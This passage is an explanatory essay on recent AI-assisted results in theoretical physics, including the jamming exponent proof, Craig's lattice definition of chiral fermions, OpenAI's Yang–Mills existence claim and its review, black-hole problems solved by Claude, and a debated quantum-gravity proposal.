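c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K,

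where D, N and K are integrals containing p and f. The 2014 paper had already established a stability condition that amounts to D = 2N, so the left side is zero. Therefore a + b = 1, unless K is zero. K is the integral of p f(1 − f), which is positive if f stays between 0 and 1. The last step shows that it does, by relating f to an equation that biologists use for spreading populations. In that equation, a quantity that starts between 0 and 1 can never leave this range.

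Parisi and Zamponi checked the argument and pointed out inconsistencies in an early version, which the model then corrected. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refined some minor steps. The two physicists edited the draft, cut passages that seemed obscure and unnecessary, and published the whole conversation. Their proof assumes that the solution underlying the 2014 theory exists and is unique, which good numerical evidence supports but no one has rigorously proved.

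The identity connects two meanings of "only just stable". In the 2014 theory, the phrase describes the space of all possible arrangements of the spheres, while in Wyart's argument it describes the network of forces in one packing. The proof shows that the two meanings are equivalent in infinitely many dimensions. Physicists already had strong reasons to believe this, but now they know why the numbers agree.

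Such a full account of the AI's part is unusual. Chen and Yin (2026), in *Exact All-Level Positivity of the Bosonic Veneziano Amplitude*, proved a property of the 1968 formula from which string theory developed. The formula contains infinitely many coefficients that must not be negative, because each is a sum of squares. String theory already implied that none is negative in up to 26 dimensions, but nobody had a complete proof from the formula itself. Chen and Yin reduced the infinitely many conditions to a single polynomial with 1,360 terms, and a computer confirmed that all its coefficients are positive whole numbers. They caution that the proof does not yet explain the result physically. Their only statement about AI is that they had assistance from GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers cannot tell whether the model found the argument or tidied up the algebra.

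### Everyday use

Most physicists who use AI do so on a smaller scale. Kagan-Kans reports that Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, credits Claude Opus in recent papers. Juan Maldacena acknowledged help from OpenAI models in two 2026 papers, and told Kagan-Kans that many physicists find AI useful for calculations that used to be too long. In a typical acknowledgement, *String Amplitudes on Integer Rectangles* (2026) credits GPT-6 Astra with derivations, computational checks and help with the manuscript, and states that its authors verified the material themselves and take responsibility for it.

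Andreas Karch, whose wrong answer Astra had found during TheoPhysEval, keeps AI agents running around the clock. He also has Astra check one of his old papers every day. It comments on nearly all of them, though some of the comments may be trivial or mistaken. OpenAI gives him an expensive ChatGPT subscription for free. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard uses agents even more heavily.

Emre Kahya, a Turkish physicist, wrote on X in October that Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced the core of his PhD thesis in 10 hours. The work had originally taken him a year and 500 pages of calculations by hand. This is his own report, and the model may have learned some of the results in training, since theses and the papers based on them are usually public. Still, few people could fill in 500 pages of algebra in a day, even if they already knew the final formula.

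AI can also find mathematics that a physicist does not know to look for. Lupsasca was stuck on an equation for the magnetic field around a pulsar, a fast-spinning dead star, when a friend suggested trying a ChatGPT model. According to the Harvard Gazette, the model found the solution in 11 minutes using an identity from an obscure 1950s Norwegian mathematics journal, but then made a typing error in the final answer.

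### Mistakes over long calculations

Small errors like this matter more in longer calculations. If an agent has a 1% chance of making an unnoticed mistake at each step, it will complete 100 steps without one only 37% of the time. On 4 gravitons, von Hippel also remarks that language models do not always keep to the original request. He suggests this tendency may even have helped in the gluon case, because a model that drifted from the general problem could have ended up at the special case that simplifies.

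Claude kept working on the nine-loop problem for days without anyone correcting it. Mistakes in that problem are unusually easy to detect, because they are likely to break one of the physical rules or make the two routes disagree. An agent has fewer such checks when nobody knows what the answer should look like. Parisi and Zamponi had a precise numerical check on the identity itself, but they still had to read the proof to find its gaps.

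The failure rate of such attempts is unknown. OpenAI and Anthropic chose problems that suited their models and publicised the successes. Strominger deliberately picked a problem that people understood well enough to state clearly, and von Hippel wondered whether the internal model had really needed only one try. Von Hippel had also challenged companies to find out whether the theory N=8 supergravity gives infinite answers at seven loops, but Anthropic's September announcement covered only the nine-loop problem.

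### Discoveries or faster work?

The jamming proof has the best claim to be a discovery made by AI. Experts had wanted a proof for 12 years and had everything they needed for it, but had not thought of the right function to multiply by. Anyone can read the conversation to see where the idea came from. But the model already knew what to prove, because people had found a + b = 1 by computing the exponents.

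In the gluon case, a model did more in one respect, because it found the statement as well as the proof. It also had more help, since the physicists had discovered that the amplitude was not zero and had worked out all the cases from which the model guessed the statement. The nine-loop amplitude is also new, but AI's contribution there is better described as speeding up the work, because Dixon's group had already developed the method and only had to continue. Most everyday use of AI also speeds up work in this way.

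All three results belong mainly to the fourth step of discovery, calculating. They overlap somewhat with the third step, because looking at one incoming gluon or multiplying by f(1 − f) turned a hard problem into an easier one. These changes are much smaller than Wilson and Fisher's decision to work in 3.99 dimensions, but they are of the same kind. They are evidence that AI can do more than carry out a procedure someone else has laid out.

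Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (November 2026) reports that Claude finished a calculation physicists had set up more than 20 years earlier. It shows that the change from hot radiation to a black hole is still abrupt when the geometry of spacetime is no longer well defined. Claude also solved a second problem by working out exactly how much the simplest form of one method can rule out when physicists use it to test possible theories of quantum gravity. Nobody knows how many calculations have been set up but left unfinished, but an agent would not need taste to work through them.

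## AI proofs about existing physical theories

Physicists have also left many proofs unfinished. They have used some theories for decades without proof that the equations are free of contradiction or fully define a theory. The most important example is the Standard Model, which describes the known particles and every force except gravity. Experiments have confirmed it at energies that differ by a factor of 10¹⁸, but *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026) points out that it has never had a complete definition.

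Physicists usually calculate with the Standard Model by adding up a series of corrections. For electric forces, each of the first few corrections is roughly 1/137 times the one before, so a few terms give very precise answers. But the number of Feynman diagrams per correction grows so fast that the nth correction behaves roughly like n!/137ⁿ. The corrections shrink until about the 137th and then grow without limit, so the series has no sum. A complete definition of the model would have to be non-perturbative, meaning that it gives exact answers without the series.

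AI's strength in mathematics carries over to proofs about existing physical theories because they need no measurements or new theory. Physicists can state many of the problems precisely, and a program such as Lean can check the proofs. The proofs often require long chains of estimates that few people want to spend years on. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) adds that AI makes prestigious problems more tempting, since nobody has to devote a career to becoming the right kind of expert first.

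A proof about a theory doesn't tell us whether nature obeys it, just as correct calculations could not settle how far the Sun bends starlight. A failure to define a theory can be more informative. Neuberger recalled in *Chiral fermions on the lattice* (1999) that twenty years of failed attempts to define theories like the Standard Model had raised the suspicion that they cannot hold up to infinitely high energies. If so, something else would have to replace them at some energy, regardless of what experiments had found so far.

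### Putting a theory on a lattice

A quantum field has a value at every point of space and time, so it has infinitely many variables, and a straightforward calculation gives infinite answers. In 1974 Kenneth Wilson replaced continuous spacetime with a lattice, a grid of separate points. Matter particles sit on the points, and a matrix U on each link between neighbouring points represents the force field.

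A lattice with 32 points in each of the four directions has 1,048,576 points and about 4.2 million links. Describing the strong force, which holds quarks together inside protons, takes eight numbers per link, or about 34 million in all. Because that number is finite, a computer can do the calculation. Physicists repeat it with smaller spacings and extrapolate to a spacing of zero. In 2008 a European team calculated the proton's mass this way, and the result agreed with the measured value to within the calculation's uncertainty of about 4%.

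The weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity, is much harder to put on a lattice. A fast particle is right-handed if its spin points along its direction of motion and left-handed if its spin points the opposite way. The strong force acts equally on both kinds, but the weak force acts only on left-handed matter particles. Physicists call a theory with this kind of imbalance chiral.

On a lattice, right-handed partners appear uninvited. The simplest case is a massless particle in one dimension of space that can only move to the right. Its energy is proportional to its momentum p. On a lattice with spacing a, the obvious replacement for p is

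sin(ap)/a.

This is almost equal to p when p is small, but it is zero again at p = π/a. Near that second zero the energy falls as the momentum rises, so the lattice contains a second particle, which moves to the left. In four dimensions each of the four components of momentum can be 0 or π/a, so one particle becomes sixteen, eight of each handedness. Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved in 1981 that, under mild assumptions, no other replacement for p avoids the extra particles.

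Wilson removed the unwanted particles from the theory of the strong force by adding a term (1 − cos(ap))/a, which is zero at p = 0 and 2/a at p = π/a. The term acts like a mass, so these particles become infinitely heavy as the spacing a shrinks to zero. But a mass term also turns left-handed particles into right-handed ones and back. If the two carry different charges, this breaks gauge invariance, the rule that results must not depend on arbitrary choices of labelling at each point, and the theory is no longer the one physicists wanted.

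### The missing angle

In the 1990s Neuberger and others found a loophole, the overlap construction. It gives the unwanted particles a large mass and keeps an exact distinction between left and right, but it makes the meaning of "left-handed" depend on the force field, which creates a new problem.

Adding up all the possible states of the matter particles gives a complex number, which has a size and an angle. Physicists know how to calculate the size, but the angle depends on how they list the left-handed states, and that list has to change whenever the force field changes. They need a rule that fixes the angle for every field. The rule must vary smoothly, depend very little on distant parts of the lattice, and respect gauge invariance. If the field changes step by step and returns to where it started, the angle may come back shifted by, say, 40 degrees, and the rule must also cancel the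 shift on every such loop.

Martin Lüscher solved the problem around 1999 for theories like electromagnetism. His solution works if the cubes of the particles' charges add up to zero. The Standard Model passes this test for hypercharge, a relative of electric charge. One generation of matter has fifteen left-handed states if we count each right-handed particle as a left-handed antiparticle. Six have hypercharge 1/6, three −2/3, three 1/3, two −1/2 and one 1. The cubes add up to

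6/216 − 24/27 + 3/27 − 2/8 + 1 = 0.

Physicists call this anomaly cancellation. In a theory without it, no choice of angle can be gauge invariant.

Lüscher's method requires shrinking the field smoothly to zero without making it too strong around any of the lattice's smallest squares. In electromagnetism, halving the potential halves the field strength everywhere. The weak and strong forces are non-abelian, meaning that the order of multiplying the link matrices matters, and their field strength has two parts. Halving the potential halves the first part but quarters the second. If the two parts are X and −X, the field strength starts at zero, but halving the potential changes it to X/2 − X/4 = X/4, which may be far too strong.

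In 1999, Neuberger was optimistic that all the essential ingredients for a full definition were in place, but physicists kept looking for other routes. For example, *A Non-Perturbative Definition of the Standard Models* (Wang and Wen, 2018) proposed obtaining the Standard Model from a lattice of quantum bits.

### Craig's strategy

In an October 2026 paper, Nathaniel Craig, a particle physicist in Santa Barbara, avoided shrinking the field by reconstructing a smooth field that fits the one on the original lattice. He then read off the smooth field's values on lattices with a third of the original spacing, a ninth and so on, and compared each lattice with the next.

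Take a closed loop of fields, and let P₀ be the shift in the angle on the original lattice, written as a complex number of size 1. Let P₁, P₂ and so on be the shifts on the finer lattices. Each comparison gives a ratio, and the ratios multiply to

(P₀/P₁)(P₁/P₂)…(Pₙ₋₁/Pₙ) = P₀/Pₙ.

The intermediate shifts cancel in the product of the ratios, so if Pₙ approaches 1 as the lattice gets finer, the product approaches P₀, the shift that the rule has to cancel. Craig therefore builds the rule from the comparisons.

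The definition of left-handed depends on whether certain eigenvalues are positive or negative, so it would jump if one of them crossed zero between two lattices. Craig's paper contains a proof that none does. The sum of the comparisons could also be infinite, because each refinement multiplies the number of lattice points by 3⁴ = 81. The field around each smallest square also gets weaker, but not by enough to offset this. Anomaly cancellation removes the largest terms, and the rest shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite.

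Finally, Pₙ might approach a number other than 1. Craig rules this out by comparing the field with an auxiliary one in which the charged particles come in matching pairs. The two members of each pair contribute opposite angles, so the total shift is zero. The difference between the two fields stops mattering as the lattice gets finer.

The proof starts with SU(5), a larger symmetry group into which one generation of the Standard Model fits neatly. Restricting that result gives the result for the Standard Model, and adding the other two generations is easy. Physicists don't know which of four closely related symmetry groups describes nature, but the result covers all four.

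### What Astra contributed, and how far to trust the result

Craig picked the problem, and *AI and Chiral Fermions* credits GPT-6 Astra with the rigorous proofs. The proofs are a large part of the work, since about half of the paper's roughly 120 pages are appendices, most of them devoted to bounds required for the argument. Craig lists OpenAI as one of his affiliations, so he has an interest in how its model is perceived.

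The supplementary material contains a Lean verification of the main proof and supporting evidence from a similar theory in two dimensions. In November, *Simulating a chiral gauge theory* (2026), by another group, called the result a breakthrough "if validated". Edward Witten was more definite, writing in *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (2026) that Craig "overcame the difficulties" with the help of several new ideas.

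Witten also reached the same goal by a slightly different route. Like Craig, he reconstructs a smooth field from the lattice, but he then puts the matter particles in continuous spacetime instead of on the lattice, so the unwanted partners never appear. Their contribution is

|det D| × exp(−iπη).

The first factor is the size, where D is the operator that governs the left-handed particles, and the second is the angle. To find η, one treats four-dimensional spacetime as the edge of a five-dimensional space and extends the field into that space. The many ways to do this all give the same angle if and only if the theory has no anomalies.

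This strongly supports Craig's conclusion because it doesn't depend on his chain of estimates. It also makes his result look less isolated, since a physicist named Hsu published the same variant while Witten was writing, and Witten lists several older proposals along roughly these lines. So experts had known most of the necessary ideas for a long time, as they had with the jamming proof, and the problem may have been closer to a solution than its reputation suggested.

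### Why it is only a candidate

Craig calls his result a "candidate" definition of the Standard Model. It gives a rule at a fixed lattice spacing, and physicists would still have to show that the lattice theory behaves like the familiar Standard Model over much larger distances. Many expect that it does, since it has the right particles and symmetries.

Shrinking the lattice spacing all the way to zero is probably impossible for the Standard Model, because the force associated with hypercharge gets stronger at short distances. A simple extrapolation makes it infinitely strong at about 10⁴¹ times the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, far beyond the range in which anyone expects the theory to apply. A lattice definition with a very small but nonzero spacing may therefore be the best available.

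Nobody can use the definition for practical calculations yet, either. Simulations of the strong force rely on Monte Carlo methods, in which a computer picks force fields at random, choosing the important ones more often. This works only if the importance of each field is a positive number. In a chiral theory it is a complex number, with an angle as well as a size, so contributions from different fields largely cancel. If the average of a million contributions, each of size 1, is only 0.001, it is about as large as the random error. The cancellation typically gets exponentially worse as the lattice grows. Witten concludes that a computer could evaluate his version in principle, but not in practice by Monte Carlo. *Simulating a chiral gauge theory* notes that nobody has yet simulated a chiral theory on a lattice with exact gauge invariance.

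### What it means for Yang–Mills theory to exist

In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the type of theory that physicists now use for the strong and weak forces. It seemed to predict massless charged particles, which nobody had seen. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a Chinese article on the theory's history, Wolfgang Pauli had earlier found something similar but left it unpublished because of this problem. Yang told visitors in 2019 that he and Mills had published mainly because the theory was so beautiful.

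Physicists later found that the strong force confines its massless particles, the gluons, inside heavier ones. Nobody had proved this from the equations, or even proved that the equations define a quantum theory. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof that, for every symmetry group of a certain class, quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions and has a mass gap.

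"Exists" means that there is a mathematical object that satisfies a list of axioms, for example that energy is never negative and that no influence travels faster than light. The usual strategy is to start from a lattice and show that the answers settle down as the spacing a shrinks to zero. For the strong force without quarks, the strength of the interaction has to shrink along with it, approximately as

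g² = 8π²/(11 ln(1/aΛ)),

where Λ is a fixed energy scale. Since g goes to zero, physicists have long expected the limit to exist. David Gross shared a Nobel Prize for discovering this weakening, called asymptotic freedom. Turning the expectation into a proof is hard because the formula applies only at short distances, and the interaction becomes strong at long ones.

### OpenAI's proof

OpenAI announced in late October 2026 that an internal model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory. DoNews reports that the announcement also covered quantum chromodynamics (the full theory of the strong force, including quarks) and a unified theory that describes the Standard Model at very short distances. A unified theory could avoid the problem with hypercharge by making hypercharge part of a larger force that weakens at short distances.

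The company did not publish the proof at first but gave it to five outside physicists led by Gross. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* from KITP, the Santa Barbara institute where Gross works, describes their task as interpreting the result. The group includes Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the prize problem's official description with Witten, and Michael Douglas, who has followed progress on the problem for twenty years.

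The written proof is 1,147 pages long, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reported on November 5. There was also a version in Lean. On November 3, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the Lean definitions and statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

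Douglas and colleagues reported on November 25 that the theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak". The Lean proof was valid, but the theorem didn't establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

A theorem could fall short in this way because a theory of particles that never interact satisfies all the usual axioms, so a proof that "some theory satisfies the axioms" would be nearly worthless. The official description of the prize problem therefore requires the theory to match the predictions of asymptotic freedom at short distances. Lean can't check whether a statement includes enough such requirements. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century, but in physics, deciding what to prove can be a large part of the problem. Before the results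 came out, 4 gravitons predicted a dispute over whether any given approach settled the matter.

### The mass gap

Besides a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, the prize problem requires a proof of the mass gap, which means that every state other than empty space has at least some positive energy Δ. A theory of light has no such minimum because photons can have arbitrarily little energy. In pure Yang–Mills theory, physicists expect the lightest particle to be a glueball, a lump of gluons.

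Physicists already have good evidence for a mass gap from lattice simulations. If there is a gap Δ, the influence of one point on another a distance r away falls off roughly as e^(−Δr). Simulations of the strong force without quarks show this behaviour and give a lightest glueball almost twice as heavy as a proton. At that mass, the influence falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, over roughly a seventh of a proton's radius. But simulations cover only a limited range of lattice spacings and sizes, and a proof would have to cover every lattice, however fine or large.

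### The reception of the Yang–Mills proof

The most common complaint was that OpenAI had announced a major result that other experts could not read. *How to destroy AI credibility with the Yang-Mills millennium problem* (Schiller, 2026) went further and presented the announcement as an example of how a press release can reduce an AI company's value. Douglas and colleagues replied that they would have held back any unsolicited claim of this importance, from anyone, until they had checked it. They thought the flaws they found justified a short, fixed delay. But they accepted that they should not set such a policy themselves, and on November 25 they released everything else they had, marked as unassessed and with a list of known problems. The committee's approval therefore covers only the first submission, and the rest of OpenAI's material has yet to be judged.

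Douglas and colleagues also found that the proof does not properly credit the earlier work it relies on. Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge had been using AI on the same problem and had posted unfinished work online. According to 4 gravitons, OpenAI's timeline puts its result before that posting.

Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*, a Russian report of November 12, complained that nobody could fully make sense of the proof. This makes the proof less useful, though no less certain. Physicists would like to learn from it why the theory behaves well, and perhaps reuse its method for the mass gap, but somebody has to understand it first. The committee plans to recruit experts and hold meetings to understand the proof.

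A more basic objection is that the theorem confirms what nearly every physicist believed. 4 gravitons explains that physicists use well-tested approximations and simulations when they apply the theory to the real world, so the missing proof seldom troubled them. A proof would matter if the approximations themselves were in dispute, but such disputes are rare.

### Two problems about black holes

Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (November 17, 2026) concerns theories that are further from experiment. The first problem is about the Hawking–Page transition, which occurs in anti-de Sitter space, the curved spacetime with an edge that also appears in the Page time problem. Hot radiation can't escape from this space, so it behaves as if in a box. Stephen Hawking and Don Page showed in 1983 that, above a certain temperature, the radiation gives way to a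 large black hole.

With three dimensions of space, a black hole of radius r has the free energy

F = r(1 − r²/L²)/(4G),

where L is the radius of curvature of the space, in units where the speed of light is 1. Nature favours the state with the lowest free energy, and the radiation's is close to zero. The black hole wins as soon as r is greater than L. There is no gradual growth from a tiny black hole, so the change is sudden, like water starting to boil.

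Holography describes the black hole as a hot gauge theory, a relative of Yang–Mills theory, at the edge of the space. The space inside has a clear geometry when the forces in the gauge theory are strong. When they are weak, the strings of string theory are as large as the curved space, and the space no longer has a definite shape. Physicists wanted to know whether the transition is still sudden when the forces are weak.

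Reed (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two black-hole problems*, dates the unfinished calculation to 2003. In that year Ofer Aharony, Shiraz Minwalla and colleagues had reduced a question of this kind to the sign of one number. They described the state of the gauge theory by a quantity u, which is zero in the phase that corresponds to radiation. Its free energy near the transition is proportional to

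m²u² + bu⁴,

where m² falls as the temperature rises. If b is positive, u grows smoothly from zero once m² becomes negative. If b is negative, a state with large u becomes favourable while m² is still positive, and u jumps. Finding b requires a three-loop calculation with a great many terms. Claude's answer, that the transition remains sudden, corresponds to a negative b.

The second problem comes from the modular bootstrap, which tests whether a proposed list of energies could belong to a consistent theory of gravity. In a spacetime with two dimensions of space, the theory at the edge lives on a circle. Let Z(β) be the sum of e^(−βE) over all its states, where E is a state's energy and β is one divided by the temperature. If the circle has length 2π, consistency requires

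Z(β) = Z(4π²/β).

The two sides are equal at β = 2π. Comparing their slopes there shows that the sum of E·e^(−2πE) over all states must be zero. Empty space has energy −c/12, where c is large when gravity is weak, so some other states must have positive energy to balance it. In a theory of gravity, these states are black holes. A few lines of algebra therefore show that a consistent theory of this kind must contain black holes.

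Comparing higher derivatives also limits how far above empty space the first new state can be. In 2009 Simeon Hellerman proved a limit of about c/6 for large c, and numerical work ten years later lowered it to about c/9.1. Black holes begin at c/12. Claude found the exact limit for the simplest version of the method, which had previously been estimated numerically. Proving that such a limit is exact requires an argument that the first new state cannot be any higher and a solution of the equations that reaches the limit. Other physicists can check these separately. If the numerical estimate is right, the simplest version cannot lower the limit to c/12, and physicists will have to use more information, such as the states' spin.

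Dobler (2026), in *Claude löst zwei offene Probleme zu Schwarzen Löchern*, attributes the solutions to two open problems about black holes to AI agents. Physicists had formulated both problems long before and knew what an answer would look like.

### Did any of these results change a prediction?

None of these proofs gives experimenters a new prediction to test. OpenAI's proof doesn't change the calculated mass of the proton. Claude's results concern spacetimes unlike ours, and physicists currently have no way to test quantum gravity in our own.

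Craig's result has the best chance of eventually affecting a prediction. In the Standard Model, the weak force can change the total number of protons and neutrons, even though every term in the usual series gives zero for this process. The process is extremely rare today, suppressed by a factor of around 10⁻¹⁶⁰, but it was probably common in the hot early universe and may help explain why the universe contains more matter than antimatter. Physicists estimate its rate from simulations that leave out the chiral matter particles. A complete lattice definition specifies the full calculation, but carrying it out would first require a way around the cancelling angles.

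## Testing theories against experiment

An AI system that never made a mistake in a calculation or proof could still be wrong about nature. This is why Marcela Carena objects that only nature can decide between consistent theories. She is not against using AI. Chang reports that her institute, Perimeter, announced an initiative in October to speed up physics research with it.

Written out as an argument, the objection has three premises:

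- Several consistent theories can agree with everything physicists have measured so far.
- Reasoning can eliminate a theory only by showing that it contradicts itself or an existing measurement.
- AI can reason, but it cannot supply new measurements.

If all of these premises are true, no AI can find out which of the remaining theories is right, however well it reasons. Only the premise about new measurements is specific to AI, so the argument doesn't show that AI is worse at physics than people.

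### Einstein's two predictions

In 1911, four years before completing general relativity, Einstein predicted that the Sun bends a grazing ray of starlight by half the angle he later predicted. He started from the equivalence principle, which says that nobody in a small laboratory can tell gravity from acceleration. It implies that a clock at a distance r from the Sun's centre runs slow by the fraction GM/(c²r). To a distant observer, light near the Sun therefore travels more slowly by the same fraction. The side of a beam nearer the Sun lags behind the other, so the beam turns towards the Sun, much as light turns when it enters glass at an angle.

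To find the total angle, one adds up the difference in speed across the beam along the whole path. For a ray that passes at a distance b from the Sun's centre, this gives

∫ GMb/(c²r³) dx = 2GM/(c²b),

where x is the distance along the ray from its closest point and r² = b² + x². For a grazing ray, b is 696,000 km and GM/c² is 1.48 km. The angle is then 4.2 millionths of a radian, or about 0.87 arcseconds, the same as in Newton's theory.

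In general relativity, the Sun also stretches the distances around it by the fraction GM/(c²r). This slows the light by the same amount again, so the angle doubles to 4GM/(c²b), or 1.75 arcseconds. The 1911 calculation left out the curvature of space, which Einstein had not yet thought of, so a careful checker could not have found a slip in it.

A third answer came from the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström. In his 1913 theory of gravity, which was free of contradictions, gravitational and inertial mass are equivalent, but light does not bend at all.

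The best measurement in 1919, from a small telescope at Sobral, was 1.98 arcseconds with a "probable error" of 0.12, which corresponds to a modern standard error of about 0.18. This result is 1.3 standard errors from Einstein's final prediction and 6.2 from the Newtonian value. The Príncipe result, 1.61 with a standard error of about 0.44, is only 1.7 standard errors from the Newtonian value, so it would not have been convincing by itself.

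A second telescope at Sobral gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian value. The astronomers set this result aside because its star images were blurred, probably because the Sun had heated and distorted a mirror. They were right, since a reanalysis of the same plates in 1979 gave about 1.55. Radio telescopes have since confirmed Einstein's value to within a few hundredths of a percent. But in 1919 the astronomers had to judge how far to trust each instrument, which they could not have done by studying the theories.

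### What reasoning can rule out

Einstein revised his prediction for how much the Sun bends starlight from 0.87 to 1.75 arcseconds without any new measurement, so reasoning can achieve a lot even if the premise about eliminating theories is true. He was looking for equations that hold for every observer, however they move, and he checked the result against old data. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory can explain. General relativity predicts this extra 43 arcseconds, while Nordström's theory predicts a shift of about 7 in the wrong direction.

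The data on Mercury therefore counted heavily against Nordström's theory before anyone photographed the eclipse. They didn't settle the matter, because unseen material near the Sun could have been disturbing Mercury's orbit, as some astronomers had proposed.

Physicists can also use consistency to work out where to look. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened, theorists had calculated how often two W bosons, which carry the weak force, scatter off each other. Without a Higgs particle or some substitute, the calculated probability passes 100% at collision energies of around 1,000 GeV. (One GeV is roughly the energy equivalent of a proton's mass.) Something new therefore had to appear at energies the LHC could reach, but theorists could not tell from this argument what it would be. Experimenters found a Higgs particle in 2012 and measured its mass at 125 GeV.

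AI could eliminate many wrong theories without a new experiment. Claude's exact limit in the modular bootstrap, for example, narrows down which theories of gravity are consistent in a simplified universe. An agent could also compare a new theory with a century of published measurements much faster than a person could. How many theories would remain depends on how much the existing data constrain them, and the data constrain theories of quantum gravity very little.

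### Why quantum gravity is the hard case

General relativity and quantum mechanics have each passed every test so far, but physicists do not know how to combine them at very high energies. When two particles of energy E collide, the effect of gravity compared with their own energy is about

(E/E_P)², where E_P = √(ħc⁵/G) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV.

E_P is the Planck energy, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The LHC collides protons at a total energy of 1.36 × 10⁴ GeV, so E/E_P is about 10⁻¹⁵ and its square is about 10⁻³⁰, which makes the effect too small for any detector to detect.

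A collider that reached the Planck energy would have to be about 10¹⁵ times as powerful as the LHC. 虎嗅网 reports that with today's technology its radius would be hundreds of light years. The LHC's ring has a radius of 4.3 km. With magnets of the same strength, the radius grows in proportion to the energy, which gives about 400 light years.

Astronomers can sometimes do better by observing effects that build up over long distances. Some physicists have suggested that quantum gravity slows light by a fraction of about E/E_P. In 2009 NASA's Fermi telescope recorded a 31 GeV particle of light from an explosion whose light had travelled for about seven billion years. The suggested effect would have delayed the particle by about 1.1 seconds, but it arrived less than 0.9 seconds after the explosion's first light. This counts against the simplest version of the idea, but most theories of quantum gravity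 do not predict such a delay, so the observation cannot help physicists choose between them.

The number of candidates is also enormous. 虎嗅网 gives the usual estimate that string theory, the most popular approach, allows about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible universes. Suppose physicists knew 25 constants of nature to ten digits each, which is more than they do, and the values in these universes were spread evenly. Only one universe in 10²⁵⁰ would match the data, but that would still leave 10²⁵⁰ universes. The assumption of an even spread is crude, and nobody can calculate the constants for most of these universes. But the calculation suggests that a faster search through known data would not be enough.

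### A proposal developed with Astra

*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026), which appeared on November 25, illustrates the problem. It proposes a quantum theory of gravity in four dimensions. Chandrasekaran, who works at Stanford and OpenAI, developed several of the paper's calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra. He writes that their exchanges lasted many months and used about 400 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. He does not credit Astra with the basic approach.

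The usual way to quantise gravity is to treat it as small ripples on a fixed background and add up corrections, as with the other forces. In pure gravity the corrections become infinite at two loops, and removing the infinities requires new constants at every further stage. Chandrasekaran avoids a fixed background. He considers a causal diamond, the set of events that can receive a signal from one event and send a signal on to a second, later event. Its boundary consists of two cones of light. One spreads from the first event and the other converges on the second, and they meet in a roughly spherical surface.

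Einstein's equations restrict which gravitational fields can exist on such a boundary. On light cones these restrictions are simple enough to solve exactly. Chandrasekaran solves them first and then applies the rules of quantum mechanics to the quantities that are still free to vary.

Chandrasekaran's main idea is to use light as a clock. A gravitational wave that crosses a cone of light focuses the cone's rays, so the cone widens more slowly and the light has to travel further before the cone reaches a given area. Limiting how far the light may travel therefore limits both the area of the diamond and the amount of gravitational radiation in it. Chandrasekaran argues that only a finite number of independent quantum states can satisfy this limit. He also argues that the focusing keeps results finite even where the usual corrections become infinite.

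From this he derives the standard formula for a black hole's entropy, which is proportional to its area, and a small correction that agrees with an earlier calculation by Ashoke Sen. At low energies he recovers Einstein's equations. These are sensible checks, but the black-hole results agree only with other calculations, since nobody has measured a black hole's entropy. A black hole as heavy as the Sun has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ degrees above absolute zero, so its radiation is far too faint to detect against the 2.7-degree radiation that fills space. The black hole's entropy is about 10⁷⁷ in natural units. Sen's correction is proportional to the logarithm of the area, so it changes the total by only about one part in 10⁷⁵.

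### Why nobody can yet check it

Four days later, Mogni (2026), in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"*, argued that Chandrasekaran had not established two central steps. One is that at least one quantum state meets the limit on the clock. In the proposal, focusing is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. But by the uncertainty principle, certain pairs of wave patterns along a light ray cannot both be close to zero, so each pair adds a minimum amount to the sum, and that amount is larger for finer patterns. If N patterns fit along part of a ray, the smallest possible total grows at least as fast as N². As N increases indefinitely, the lowest possible clock reading exceeds any limit, and no states are left.

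Physicists often deal with such infinities by subtracting the part that is present even in empty space. Mogni finds that this causes the opposite problem for a simplified clock, because infinitely many states then meet the limit. Chandrasekaran needs a finite number greater than zero. The other disputed step is his argument that the number is finite, which involves cutting the diamond in two and gluing it back together. Mogni shows that one form of this gluing gives a finite result only if the number of states is already finite.

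These results do not refute the proposal. Mogni's proof that the states disappear covers only weak waves on a perfectly round background, and he leaves open whether they also disappear in the full theory. Chandrasekaran writes that a rigorous proof about the clock "remains to be done".

Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, is harsher and concludes that the paper does not come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. He suggests three checks for any candidate:

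- It should give the right entropy for a black hole by counting the black hole's microscopic states. He objects that Chandrasekaran uses an older, indirect method instead.
- It should have the symmetry of general relativity, in which the choice of coordinates makes no difference. He objects that Chandrasekaran imposes this as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies the axioms.
- It should reduce to general relativity when quantum effects are negligible. Chandrasekaran argues that it does, but Oppenheim objects that the argument relies on an energy operator that he never constructs.

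Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this type of theory and check the paper against each. They found 21 and judged that the paper solves one, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven. Oppenheim did not check every detail of their work. He is an expert critic but not a disinterested one, because he is developing a rival theory in which gravity is not quantum.

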